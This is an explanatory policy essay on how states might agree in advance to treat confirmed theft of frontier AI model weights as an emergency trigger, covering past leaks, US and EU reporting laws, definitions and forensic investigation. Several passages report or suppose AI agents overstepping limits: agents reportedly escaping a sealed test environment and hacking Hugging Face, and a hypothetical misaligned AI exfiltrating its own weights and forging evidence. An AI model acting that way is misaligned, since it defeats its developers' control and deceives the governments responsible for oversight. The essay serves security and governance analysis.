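# Confirmed theft of frontier AI model weights as a trigger for an international emergency response

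## Stolen model weights and the idea of an emergency trigger

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the software and chips to run them, can use or alter the model without its developer's involvement. Weight theft means copying weights out of their owner's control without permission. Under one idea for governing advanced AI, states would commit in advance to emergency measures that would begin once a certifier confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability existing at the time, and a certifier is the person or body entitled to declare that the theft has happened. A condition that starts such measures is usually called a trigger.

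Confirmation here means a finding, to a stated standard of proof, that someone stole model weights. Attribution is a finding of who did it. They require different evidence and take different amounts of time, so a rule that treats them as a single finding will be hard to apply.

### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the results, and the last layer produces a score for every word fragment that could come next. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words, until the scores predict real text well. Further training gets the model to answer questions, write code and refuse some requests. The developer's spending on chips, power, data and staff produces a set of files containing the final weights.

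Weight files can be copied exactly, so a stolen copy has the same abilities as the original, and the thief pays none of the cost of training. The files can also be transferred quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A trillion weights at one byte each would take a little over two hours. The thief still lacks the staff who know how to build the next version, usually the training data, and the racks of specialised chips needed to run a very large model for many users at once.

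After a theft, the owner still has its own files, so it may not notice that they were copied. A developer that sells access over the internet can log what customers ask, turn away suspicious ones and fix a fault for everybody at once, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. The holder can also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said of models with published weights that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" or "monitor their usage", as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The same is true of stolen models.

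If a thief holds the only stolen copy on a known server, police or an intelligence service might in principle seize it. Once the thief has passed it on, nobody can show that every stolen copy is gone. Emergency measures could slow further spread or prepare people for what a holder might do with the model, but they could not undo the theft.

### Distillation, open release and stolen access

Much of the public argument about "stolen AI" concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the parent). Distillation requires one or more accounts with the parent's developer and a large number of queries. The student has its own weights and usually imitates only part of the parent's behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November joint report with the House's China committee that much of China's apparent progress rests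 on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if the committee is right, this kind of extraction does not involve copying the parent's weights.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3, which Shepard and Eastland describe as a rival to the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Like stolen weights, published weights cannot be recalled and can be retrained, but downloading them is not theft because their owner has made them public.

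An intruder may also gain use of a model without obtaining its weights. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, through an outside vendor's systems. A letter that Rep. Latta's office published describes the episode as "not model-weight theft". That description is correct because the model never left the machines that served it, so Anthropic could shut those users out.

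### The record of stolen and leaked weights

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated fiction and images. Its image model, built on the openly released Stable Diffusion, soon circulated as a torrent, a download that users share directly with each other. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights into their own models, and these derivatives spread widely. NovelAI confirmed the breach, making this a very clear case of theft, but no government had reason to treat the loss of an image generator as a security matter.

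In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan. Nobody had to break into Meta, because people outside the company already had the files. Meta sent takedown notices, but the files kept spreading, and that July it published a successor under a licence that allowed most commercial use. LLaMA was the nearest of the early cases to the frontier, though OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, within two weeks of the leak.

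In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that it behaved like models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, in a compressed form that carried a watermark (a mark added so that the maker can recognise its work). Here too, the leaker had permission to access the weights but broke the terms under which the customer held them.

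The most recent and least clear incident involves two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models, mostly open-weight ones, for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) sets out the sequence in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own job. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and published an updated notice on 9 November.

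In that notice, Fireworks acknowledged that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted. (Secrets are passwords and keys that let people and programs into a system.) *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*, from Cybernews, lists model weights and datasets belonging to "certain customers". Reports differ on which intrusion exposed this material. Inc. Russia mentions weights in an account that starts with the 23 October attack and omits the earlier one, while Greig places "datasets and other AI-related data" in the second breach. Bloomberg's version is probably the one to follow because it quotes the notice most directly.

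So the models belonged to customers of Fireworks. The company has not named those customers in any published account of the notice, and no report connects the models with a frontier developer. Three affected customers have come forward, and none has reported losing weights. Uber lost drivers' personal data. Notion, which makes office software, lost some customers' data, including AI chat transcripts, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*. Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed the loss of session records, credentials and some archived code, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

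The missing weights could still be valuable even though Fireworks mostly hosts open-weight models, because a customer's version of an open model can contain a lot of proprietary training. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5, under an arrangement that ran through Fireworks, and a Cursor vice president said the company's own training made up about three quarters of the total computation, as Financial Express reports in *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. (Nobody has reported the theft of Composer 2.) It is also unclear whether "incomplete" means a partly trained model, which may run perfectly well, or a fragment of a file, which may not run at all. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, by the Chinese reporter 杨亮 (2026), translates the word as "unfinished", which suggests the first reading, but one translator's choice is weak evidence.

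For anyone drafting a trigger, the dates in the Fireworks case matter more than the models involved. According to 杨亮, when Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had confirmed only that someone had reached internal secrets and had found no sign that model data had leaked. A month later, it announced that model data had leaked. Anyone who had treated the first notice as final would have been wrong, even though the company had not been dishonest.

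Fireworks blames a well-known criminal group for the first breach and ties the breaches to "LLMjacking", a trade in which thieves take over a firm's access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. People in that business want access keys, and they seem to have taken the weights incidentally. Fireworks has since revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, but there is no equivalent way to make the stolen weights unusable.

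The International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, states that no weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Taken literally, this is contradicted by the NovelAI case, but it makes sense as a claim about theft from the developers of leading general-purpose models, which is the assessment's concern. LLaMA and Miqu were leaked through people who had received the weights with permission, so whether they count depends on whether a breach of licence is theft. The Fireworks case came ten months after the cut-off. On the narrower reading, the statement still held in late November 2026, since nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. But such a theft could go unconfirmed, because a company that had lost its weights could have good reasons to keep quiet.

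### What members of Congress have asked

In April 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He asked whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they dealt with disloyal employees, and whether they had a policy of telling the government when they detected a threat (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). The last question suggests that the government could count on hearing little from companies about such threats, whatever reporting laws apply.

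On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. He also asked what defences they had in place. At a hearing in April he had pressed witnesses about distillation (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, writes that few cases of weight theft are known, though there are many reports of distillation. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington replied to Reuters before it published, and none of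 the five companies is known to have made a reply public since. Full answers would be the best available evidence of how often anyone tries to steal weights.

### An emergency, or only espionage

Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI.

His first reason is that theft removes the developer's safeguards. A developer may withhold a model, or some of its abilities, because the model could help an amateur attack a power grid or make a pathogen. If a thief sells or publishes the weights, those abilities pass to people whom the developer would have refused and whom no government is watching. A thief who tells nobody does less harm of this sort, but may have worse security than the victim, which could let a second thief steal the weights.

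The second reason concerns the race between states. *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* (The Cipher Brief) argues that the greatest danger lies in models that companies use internally and have not released, since China could use them for military and economic purposes. A government that believed it was a year ahead and suddenly learned that its rival had caught up might cut short its safety testing to regain the lead. It might also consider sabotage, or an attack on the data centres where its rival was running the copy. No case has tested this forecast of how frightened governments behave, but it explains why the rival, too, might want a procedure in place beforehand.

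The opposing view is that weight theft is espionage, a serious but familiar problem. States have long stolen one another's designs, and the victims have responded with arrests, sanctions, expulsions and better security. Much of the discussion in Washington already treats weight theft this way. Banks framed his questions in terms of spies and insiders, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the House Judiciary Committee was studying weights as a matter of espionage and theft. Neither he nor the committee was arguing against an emergency rule, but both were treating the problem as one that existing institutions handle. A sceptic can add that stolen weights become outdated within months, and that a thief without enough chips can do little with a very large model.

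Stealing model weights differs from ordinary espionage most in how soon the thief can use what was stolen. A country that has the chips to run a stolen model can start using it the same week, whereas one that steals the plans of a fighter aircraft still needs years and factories to learn to build it. Governments therefore have less time for the slow remedies they usually apply to espionage.

Sceptics have a better argument in Kimi K3. If anyone can download a model that competes with the leading American products, the theft of a similarly strong model changes little, and it would be odd for states to declare an emergency over the theft while tolerating the release. A theft is more serious the further the stolen model is ahead of the best freely available one. "Espionage" is an adequate description when that lead is small, but not when the developer had judged the stolen model too dangerous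 to release.

### Why agree on it beforehand

Suppose there is no rule for deciding when a theft of model weights is an emergency, and a large American developer finds signs that someone has stolen a copy of its best model. The company's lawyers want to say as little as possible. Some officials in Washington are sure that China did it and want to act before the evidence is in. Beijing denies everything and suggests that the company invented the theft to win protection from competitors. Other governments wait to see whether Washington or Beijing reacts more strongly. They all argue over whether the event is an emergency, already knowing which answer would serve their own interests.

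A trigger moves that argument to an earlier date. The parties decide in calm conditions what counts as a theft, who certifies it, what proof is needed, and what each of them must then do. When something happens, they only have to settle the facts. The parties can't fully predict who will be the victim and who the accused, which gives them all some interest in fair terms. American companies are the more likely victims because a few of them own so many of the models worth stealing. But thieves can rob Chinese developers too, and a criminal gang that obtained a dangerous model would be a problem for both governments.

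The AI itself could also be a party to the argument. If a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, copied its own weights out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration), it would gain from every week that governments spent suspecting one another. It could forge records that pointed to a foreign service, or give officials on each side plausible reasons to doubt the other. Nobody has documented a case of this, but Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents hacked into outside systems. An advance agreement does not stop anyone from forging evidence, but it does prevent a forger from taking the easier route of keeping people arguing about what the evidence would mean if it were true.

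The drawback of a trigger agreed in advance is rigidity. A rule drafted in 2026 may oblige governments to respond to the theft of a model that has since become harmless, or may fail to cover a kind of theft that nobody had thought of. Governments also dislike binding themselves, which may partly explain why no international agreement in force is known to contain such a trigger. Donald Trump said on 29 September 2026, the day before Khanna's letters, that technology executives had accepted voluntary standards for AI, but voluntary standards for companies do not commit any state to act when weights are stolen.

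## Deciding which events count as theft

A careful definition of theft settles in advance whether the emergency measures apply in ambiguous cases. Suppose an intruder spends a week on the servers that hold a developer's best model, and the logs do not show whether the intruder took any files. The developer might call this a breach, a rival government might call it a failed attempt, and a worried ally might call it a theft. All three may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the measures apply. The same disagreement could arise if an engineer took a copy home, or if a thief got two thirds of a model from last year.

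Three American states and the European Union have already written rules on when a developer must report the loss of model weights. A report to an agency is a much lighter consequence than an international emergency, but the wording of these rules is the closest that exists to what a trigger would need.

### What the reporting rules cover

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires anyone who has trained a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident". These incidents include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury". (Exfiltration means moving data out of the systems meant to hold it.) The same clause appears in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which both take effect on 1 January 2027.

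Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) promise to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights".

| Rule | Event involving weights | Harm required | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | "death or bodily injury" | "discovering" the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
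| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | A "determination", or facts that establish "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Facts that establish "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
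| European Commission, Code of Practice | "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | None in the clause | Becoming aware; it is enough to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" | Five days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

How sure a company must be before the deadline starts running can matter more than the number of days it then has. A company that is still investigating can say it has not yet "discovered" anything, so California's 15 days may begin weeks after the first alarm. "Reasonable belief" also covers a company that has the facts but has avoided drawing the conclusion. Fireworks, the hosting company, announced a model leak a month after finding no sign of one. The deadline would have started running late in that month under a discovery standard, and possibly at the beginning under a suspicion standard.

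Fireworks also illustrates a gap in the three state laws, which require whoever trained the frontier model to report. A cloud provider or customer that loses a copy of someone else's model has no duty to report under these clauses, and the developer can't report a loss it doesn't know about.

The required reports contain little detail. In all three states, the developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Signatories of the EU Code must report more, including the chain of events, the model involved and their response, and must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. None of the four rules specifically requires the developer to say how much of the model was taken or where it went, which a certifier would want to know first.

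Penalties for failing to report are modest too. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones from a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights of an unreleased frontier model. The developer is certain of it within a day, and nobody has been harmed.

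The California, New York and Illinois laws would not require the developer to report this theft. The weights clause applies only if there is a death or an injury. All three laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life, but only for an event that is already a critical safety incident. Another clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than a billion dollars in lost property, including intangible property. A stolen frontier model might be worth that much, but the loss has to come from something the model does, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control, and in this example a person copied the weights.

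In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, found the same weakness in the state laws when they examined this case. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they concluded that the laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and they doubted that the break-in met every part of that test. They argue that a law should not require a company to already have the information that reporting is meant to produce. They think model theft should be reportable "even in the absence of harm".

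The paper's argument is even stronger for theft than for the case it covers. The clock on a stolen model starts only after the developer learns that somebody was hurt and that the stolen copy contributed. The developer has no logs from that copy, so it might never find out.

New York enacted a better rule but replaced it before it took effect. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm". The examples included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights", according to the National Law Review. A silent theft of a dangerous model would probably have qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected to the bill for imposing broad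 duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Her objection was fair, since "malicious use" of weights could mean almost anything, but the legislature could have kept "theft" and dropped the rest.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a report of the silent theft, but a reluctant company could argue that the five-day deadline doesn't apply. The deadline covers breaches that the "involvement" of a company's model "led to", and the company could say that a model doesn't cause a breach by being stolen. This argument is weak, because the clause refers to "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets only make sense if it also covers ordinary exfiltration by people.

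The other, more serious argument is that a silent theft is not a "serious incident". Where the Code uses a term that the EU's AI Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could claim that a silent theft has had none of these. A regulator could answer that losing exclusive control of the weights is itself serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

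The Code of Practice is best read as requiring signatories to report the theft, but signing is optional. Companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Even a prompt report might stay within one government. California, Illinois and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California and Illinois allow officials to pass the reports to the federal government, and New York allows officials to pass them to "other governmental entities", but none of the three laws names a foreign government or an international body. The EU has a clearer route. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows it to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. An international trigger therefore needs its own duty to report that does not depend on harm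 and also binds whoever was holding the weights.

### Borderline events

Arnold and Llerena suggest covering a wide range of events where reporting takes little work, and keeping narrow categories for heavier obligations. Drafters of a trigger could similarly require reports of many events but let only a few start the emergency measures. But the narrow categories in today's state laws mostly depend on harm, which is the wrong test for a rule meant to work before anyone is hurt. It makes more sense to narrow a trigger by which model the thief took and how much of it.

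The state clauses treat access the same as exfiltration, even without proof of copying. The argument for this is that a competent intruder who could read the files for a week probably took them, and that waiting for proof gives the thief more time. However, access also includes cases where an employee noticed a wrongly set permission and never used it. If access alone triggered the emergency measures, the first few false alarms would probably discredit the rule. Access should trigger a report and an investigation, and the certifier should decide from the evidence whether copying followed.

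**A partial copy.** Developers usually split a large model across many files, and a thief may take them over months so that no single transfer looks like the theft of a model. An incomplete copy can still be useful. Researchers have removed whole layers from open models and recovered much of the lost performance with some retraining. Miqu also still worked after compression. Theft is therefore better judged by whether the stolen part runs, or whether the thief could repair it for a small fraction of the original training cost, than by the percentage of files taken. By this test, an encrypted copy doesn't count until the thief also has the key.

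**An older or smaller model.** Under the state laws, a model that has crossed the computing threshold remains a frontier model permanently, however ordinary it becomes. Developers don't have to report incidents involving small models below the threshold, although California and Illinois encourage them to. Small models deserve some attention because a developer can train one on the outputs of its best model and keep many of the dangerous abilities in a file that is easier to steal and cheaper to run. The decision should depend on what the stolen model can do compared with models anyone can download, which can't be determined from its age or size alone.

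The drafters should count an employee's copy as theft once it is somewhere the company can't reach, even if the employee was allowed to open the files. An engineer who breaks the rules by putting the files on a company laptop would not meet this test, because the company can still take the laptop back. Permission to open the files is the usual excuse for treating copying as a personnel matter, but the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu had permission too, and a buyer does not care how the seller got the weights. The state laws address this danger elsewhere in their text by requiring large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from transfer "by internal or external parties". Signatories of the EU Code must run background checks on staff who can read or change unreleased weights, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*.

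Accidental publication of a model's weights may be worse than a theft, since thousands of people may download them. It is also the easiest case to confirm because the files were public. However, "theft" sounds like the wrong word when nobody broke in, and a developer may lawfully publish its weights on purpose, so the emergency would depend on what the developer meant to do. The drafters could deal with this by asking whether the developer had authorised publication before it happened, which would stop a company from later changing its account of whether the release was deliberate.

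**Self-exfiltration.** The EU Code names self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights out. The state laws might cover it under the fourth kind of incident, which requires deception but not harm. A developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to copy itself out, but not a spy who stole the same model. A trigger should cover both, and the simplest way is to define the event without mentioning a human thief. A model might also copy itself to another of the developer's own servers and run there without the staff's knowledge, in which case the developer would own the machine but not control the copy.

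**Distillation** can erode a developer's lead as much as a theft would, but it leaves no stolen file to find. It can involve anywhere from a few thousand queries to many millions, and a government that wanted an emergency could allege it on almost any day. Trade law and the developers' terms of use should handle it. But queries can also extract a model's actual weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the weights of one layer from each of two small OpenAI models, for under $20. That was far too little to run either model, but if anyone ever extracted a whole model this way, it should count as theft, because the thief would have the weights.

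### Fixing which models count

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights, all in use for every fragment, would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. The developer can work out before training starts whether a model will qualify.

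This number becomes outdated quickly, however. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) notes that it mirrors the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that rate has held, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 4 × 10^24 in November 2026, roughly one twenty-fifth as much. The threshold would then cover models that have become unremarkable and miss efficient ones that are dangerous.

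From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. One aim of the review is a definition that outsiders can verify, which would matter a great deal in a dispute between governments because the developer holds the records of a training run. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then enact, and a threshold in a treaty would be harder to change than one in state law.

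Capability tests measure the danger more directly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company safety policies. Nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. In the versions that METR compiled, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a significant ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk involved giving novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

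OpenAI's threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model remains above it even after a freely downloadable model can do the same. Meta's wording lets a model fall below the threshold once other tools offer the same help. This suits a trigger better, but somebody has to repeat the comparison every time a strong open model appears, perhaps several times a year.

Developers also run many of these tests themselves, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's full abilities. Only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to do so. If the parties left testing until after a theft, the owner and the accused state would each have a reason to want a particular score.

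The third option is a register of named models, so that any argument over which models count takes place before a theft. In New York, large developers must file disclosure statements and the new office must publish a list of those that have filed, but the list will name companies, not models. The EU's AI Office receives a report on each signatory's model by the time it goes on the market, with updates at least every six months for the most capable ones. This is closer to what a trigger needs, but the reports start too late to cover unreleased models. The three state laws could help fill that gap, because they require large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments of models in internal use, normally every three months.

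A register is out of date as soon as a developer finishes a new model, but adding an entry takes an afternoon, whereas changing a treaty threshold could take years. The parties could use training computation to decide which models a developer has to submit, and capability tests to decide which of those to list. Each entry could lapse after a year unless somebody renewed it. Because a list of unreleased models would also help thieves, the parties might keep it secret and deposit only a cryptographic hash of each entry with the certifier. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets someone prove later what the file contained without revealing it now. A model could still be stolen before anyone has listed it. The rule could allow late entries if independent testers confirmed the model's abilities, though that would bring back some of the argument the register is supposed to prevent.

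### A working definition

With those choices made, the definition can be short:

*A theft of model weights has occurred when a usable copy of a listed model exists outside authorised control.*

A model is listed if it was on the register when it was copied, or if the parties added it later under the rule for late entries. The certifier proves this from the register.

A usable copy is a set of weights that runs with most of the original's abilities, or that somebody could restore to that level using less than a fixed share of the original training computation, say 1 per cent. A copy can meet this definition even if it is compressed or the thief lacks the chips to run it. The certifier can often test whether a copy is usable without finding it. If the records show which files the thief took, the owner can run the same files on its own machines and see what they do.

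Authorised control means the owner, or someone the owner has allowed to hold the weights, can still decide who uses the copy and can delete it. The certifier can show that a copy is outside this control with records of a transfer to an unapproved machine or with a copy found elsewhere. Drafters should say what happens when a government orders a developer on its territory to hand over the weights, since the developer might call this a seizure while the government calls it a lawful use of its authority.

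The certifier does not have to prove harm to anyone, or the taker's intent or identity. The standard of proof for each element is a separate choice for the drafters.

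## Finding proof of copying in the owner's systems

The first evidence of a theft usually comes from the owner's records, because the owner still has the machines the weights were copied from. Those records can support four different findings, all of which news reports tend to call a "breach".

| Finding | Meaning | Records that support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone without permission was able to read the weight files | Logins, use of stolen passwords or keys, changes to permissions | Whether they opened the files |
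| Copying | Someone duplicated enough of the files to make a usable model | Storage logs with the account, file, time and bytes read; a duplicate on another machine | Whether the copy left |
| Removal | A copy reached a machine or device outside the owner's control | Network records of a transfer of matching size; traces of an external drive | Whether it arrived intact, and who has it now |
| Possession | Somebody else has a working copy | Files on a seized or public server; tests on a suspect model | How they got it |

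Only removal or possession of a usable copy meets the working definition. The owner may make these findings in a different order. If the files turn up on a public website, the owner has proof of possession on the first day but may never find a record of the earlier steps.

### The order of the investigation

Investigators first preserve the evidence. Most systems delete old log entries automatically, and an intruder who is still inside may delete more. The investigators switch off automatic deletion, copy the logs to storage that the company's ordinary administrators can't alter, and compute a hash of each copy so that a certifier can later check that nobody has changed it. They also want the affected machines left running, because turning them off erases the contents of their memory. The owner wants to shut the intruder out at once, so a reasonable compromise is to disconnect the machines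 from outside networks but leave the power on.

Next, investigators work out who could have read the weights. The list has to cover everyone who had permission at any time in the suspect period, including former staff, automated accounts, backup systems and outside companies that host the model. If the developer let hundreds of researchers open the complete files, all of them are possible sources. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, advises developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and let fewer people reach them. This step goes quickly if the owner has done so. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require anyone to have free access to the complete files.

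The third source of evidence is the storage logs, which can show which account read which file, when, and how many bytes it took. Every server that runs the model loads all the weights when it starts, so complete reads are normal. Investigators look for reads that don't fit, such as one by a machine that never went on to serve the model, or one from an engineer's account while the engineer was on holiday. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) considers a thief who uses an insider's credentials to download weights from the model registry, the store from which a company's systems fetch their models. It recommends watching for registry downloads much larger than routine requests, and for the unexplained promotion of a test model to live use, which can put the files where they are easier to steal. A clean storage log doesn't rule out copying, because an intruder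 who already controls a server running the model may not need to read the files again.

Investigators then look for signs that the data left the network. Network equipment can record the source, destination, time and size of each transfer, but usually not the contents, since thieves encrypt what they send. Investigators therefore compare the amount of data an account read with the amount sent out afterwards. For example, an account might read a terabyte, and about a terabyte might then go to an outside storage service. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* treats such a match as a sign of "smash-and-grab" theft. Before relying on it, investigators have to rule out backups and the developer's own transfers between data centres, which can be just as large.

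After checking the logs, investigators copy the disks of the servers involved and search them for malware, command histories and leftover archive files. They also examine the laptops, phones and external drives of people who could read the weights, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox and carrying one out of the building leaves nothing in the network records. The amount of evidence can be large. Hugging Face, for example, had more than 17,000 attacker actions to analyse after its July intrusion, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

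Investigators search for copies outside the owner's systems last, unless somebody has already published the files. They can check torrent and model-sharing sites and, with a court order or the provider's consent, the rented servers that the intruder used. An exact copy has the same hash as the original. Altering the files changes the hash, so to identify an altered copy, investigators have to test the suspect model for the stolen model's fingerprint, a measurable property that shows one model was derived from the other.

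AI developers do not seem to have a common procedure for any of this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. They ranked playbooks for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells AI security services, and the firm helped design the interviews, but this recommendation would be hard to dispute.

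### Storm-0558: a proven theft with no known route

Investigators can be sure that somebody holds a stolen secret and still never learn how they got it. In 2023 a hacking group based in China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

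When someone logs in to a Microsoft mailbox, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that opens the mailbox, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make tokens that the mail servers accept as genuine. This key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open corporate and government mailboxes too.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its analysts saw unusual access to the department's mail systems. The next day their own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and the department contacted Microsoft. The rule had given false alarms before, and it depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. For ten days Microsoft made the usual assumption that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into devices. On 26 June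 it discovered that the intruders were using access tokens signed with a 2016 key, which it had planned to retire in 2021, and that its own identity system had not issued the tokens. By the end of 27 June it had high confidence that somebody had stolen the key.

The only proof that the key had been copied was its use. Only someone with the key could have signed the tokens, and Microsoft had not signed them. After Microsoft revoked the key, none of its own systems used it, so every further attempt to sign with it came from the intruders. This helped Microsoft establish that the intruders had compromised 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. They had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

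Finding out how the key had left was much harder. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. On 6 September it published its answer in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021, and the automatic snapshot of the crash (a "crash dump") contained the key by mistake. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the exfiltration, because it had not kept them long enough, but called this route "the most probable mechanism". It also declared the technical investigation over.

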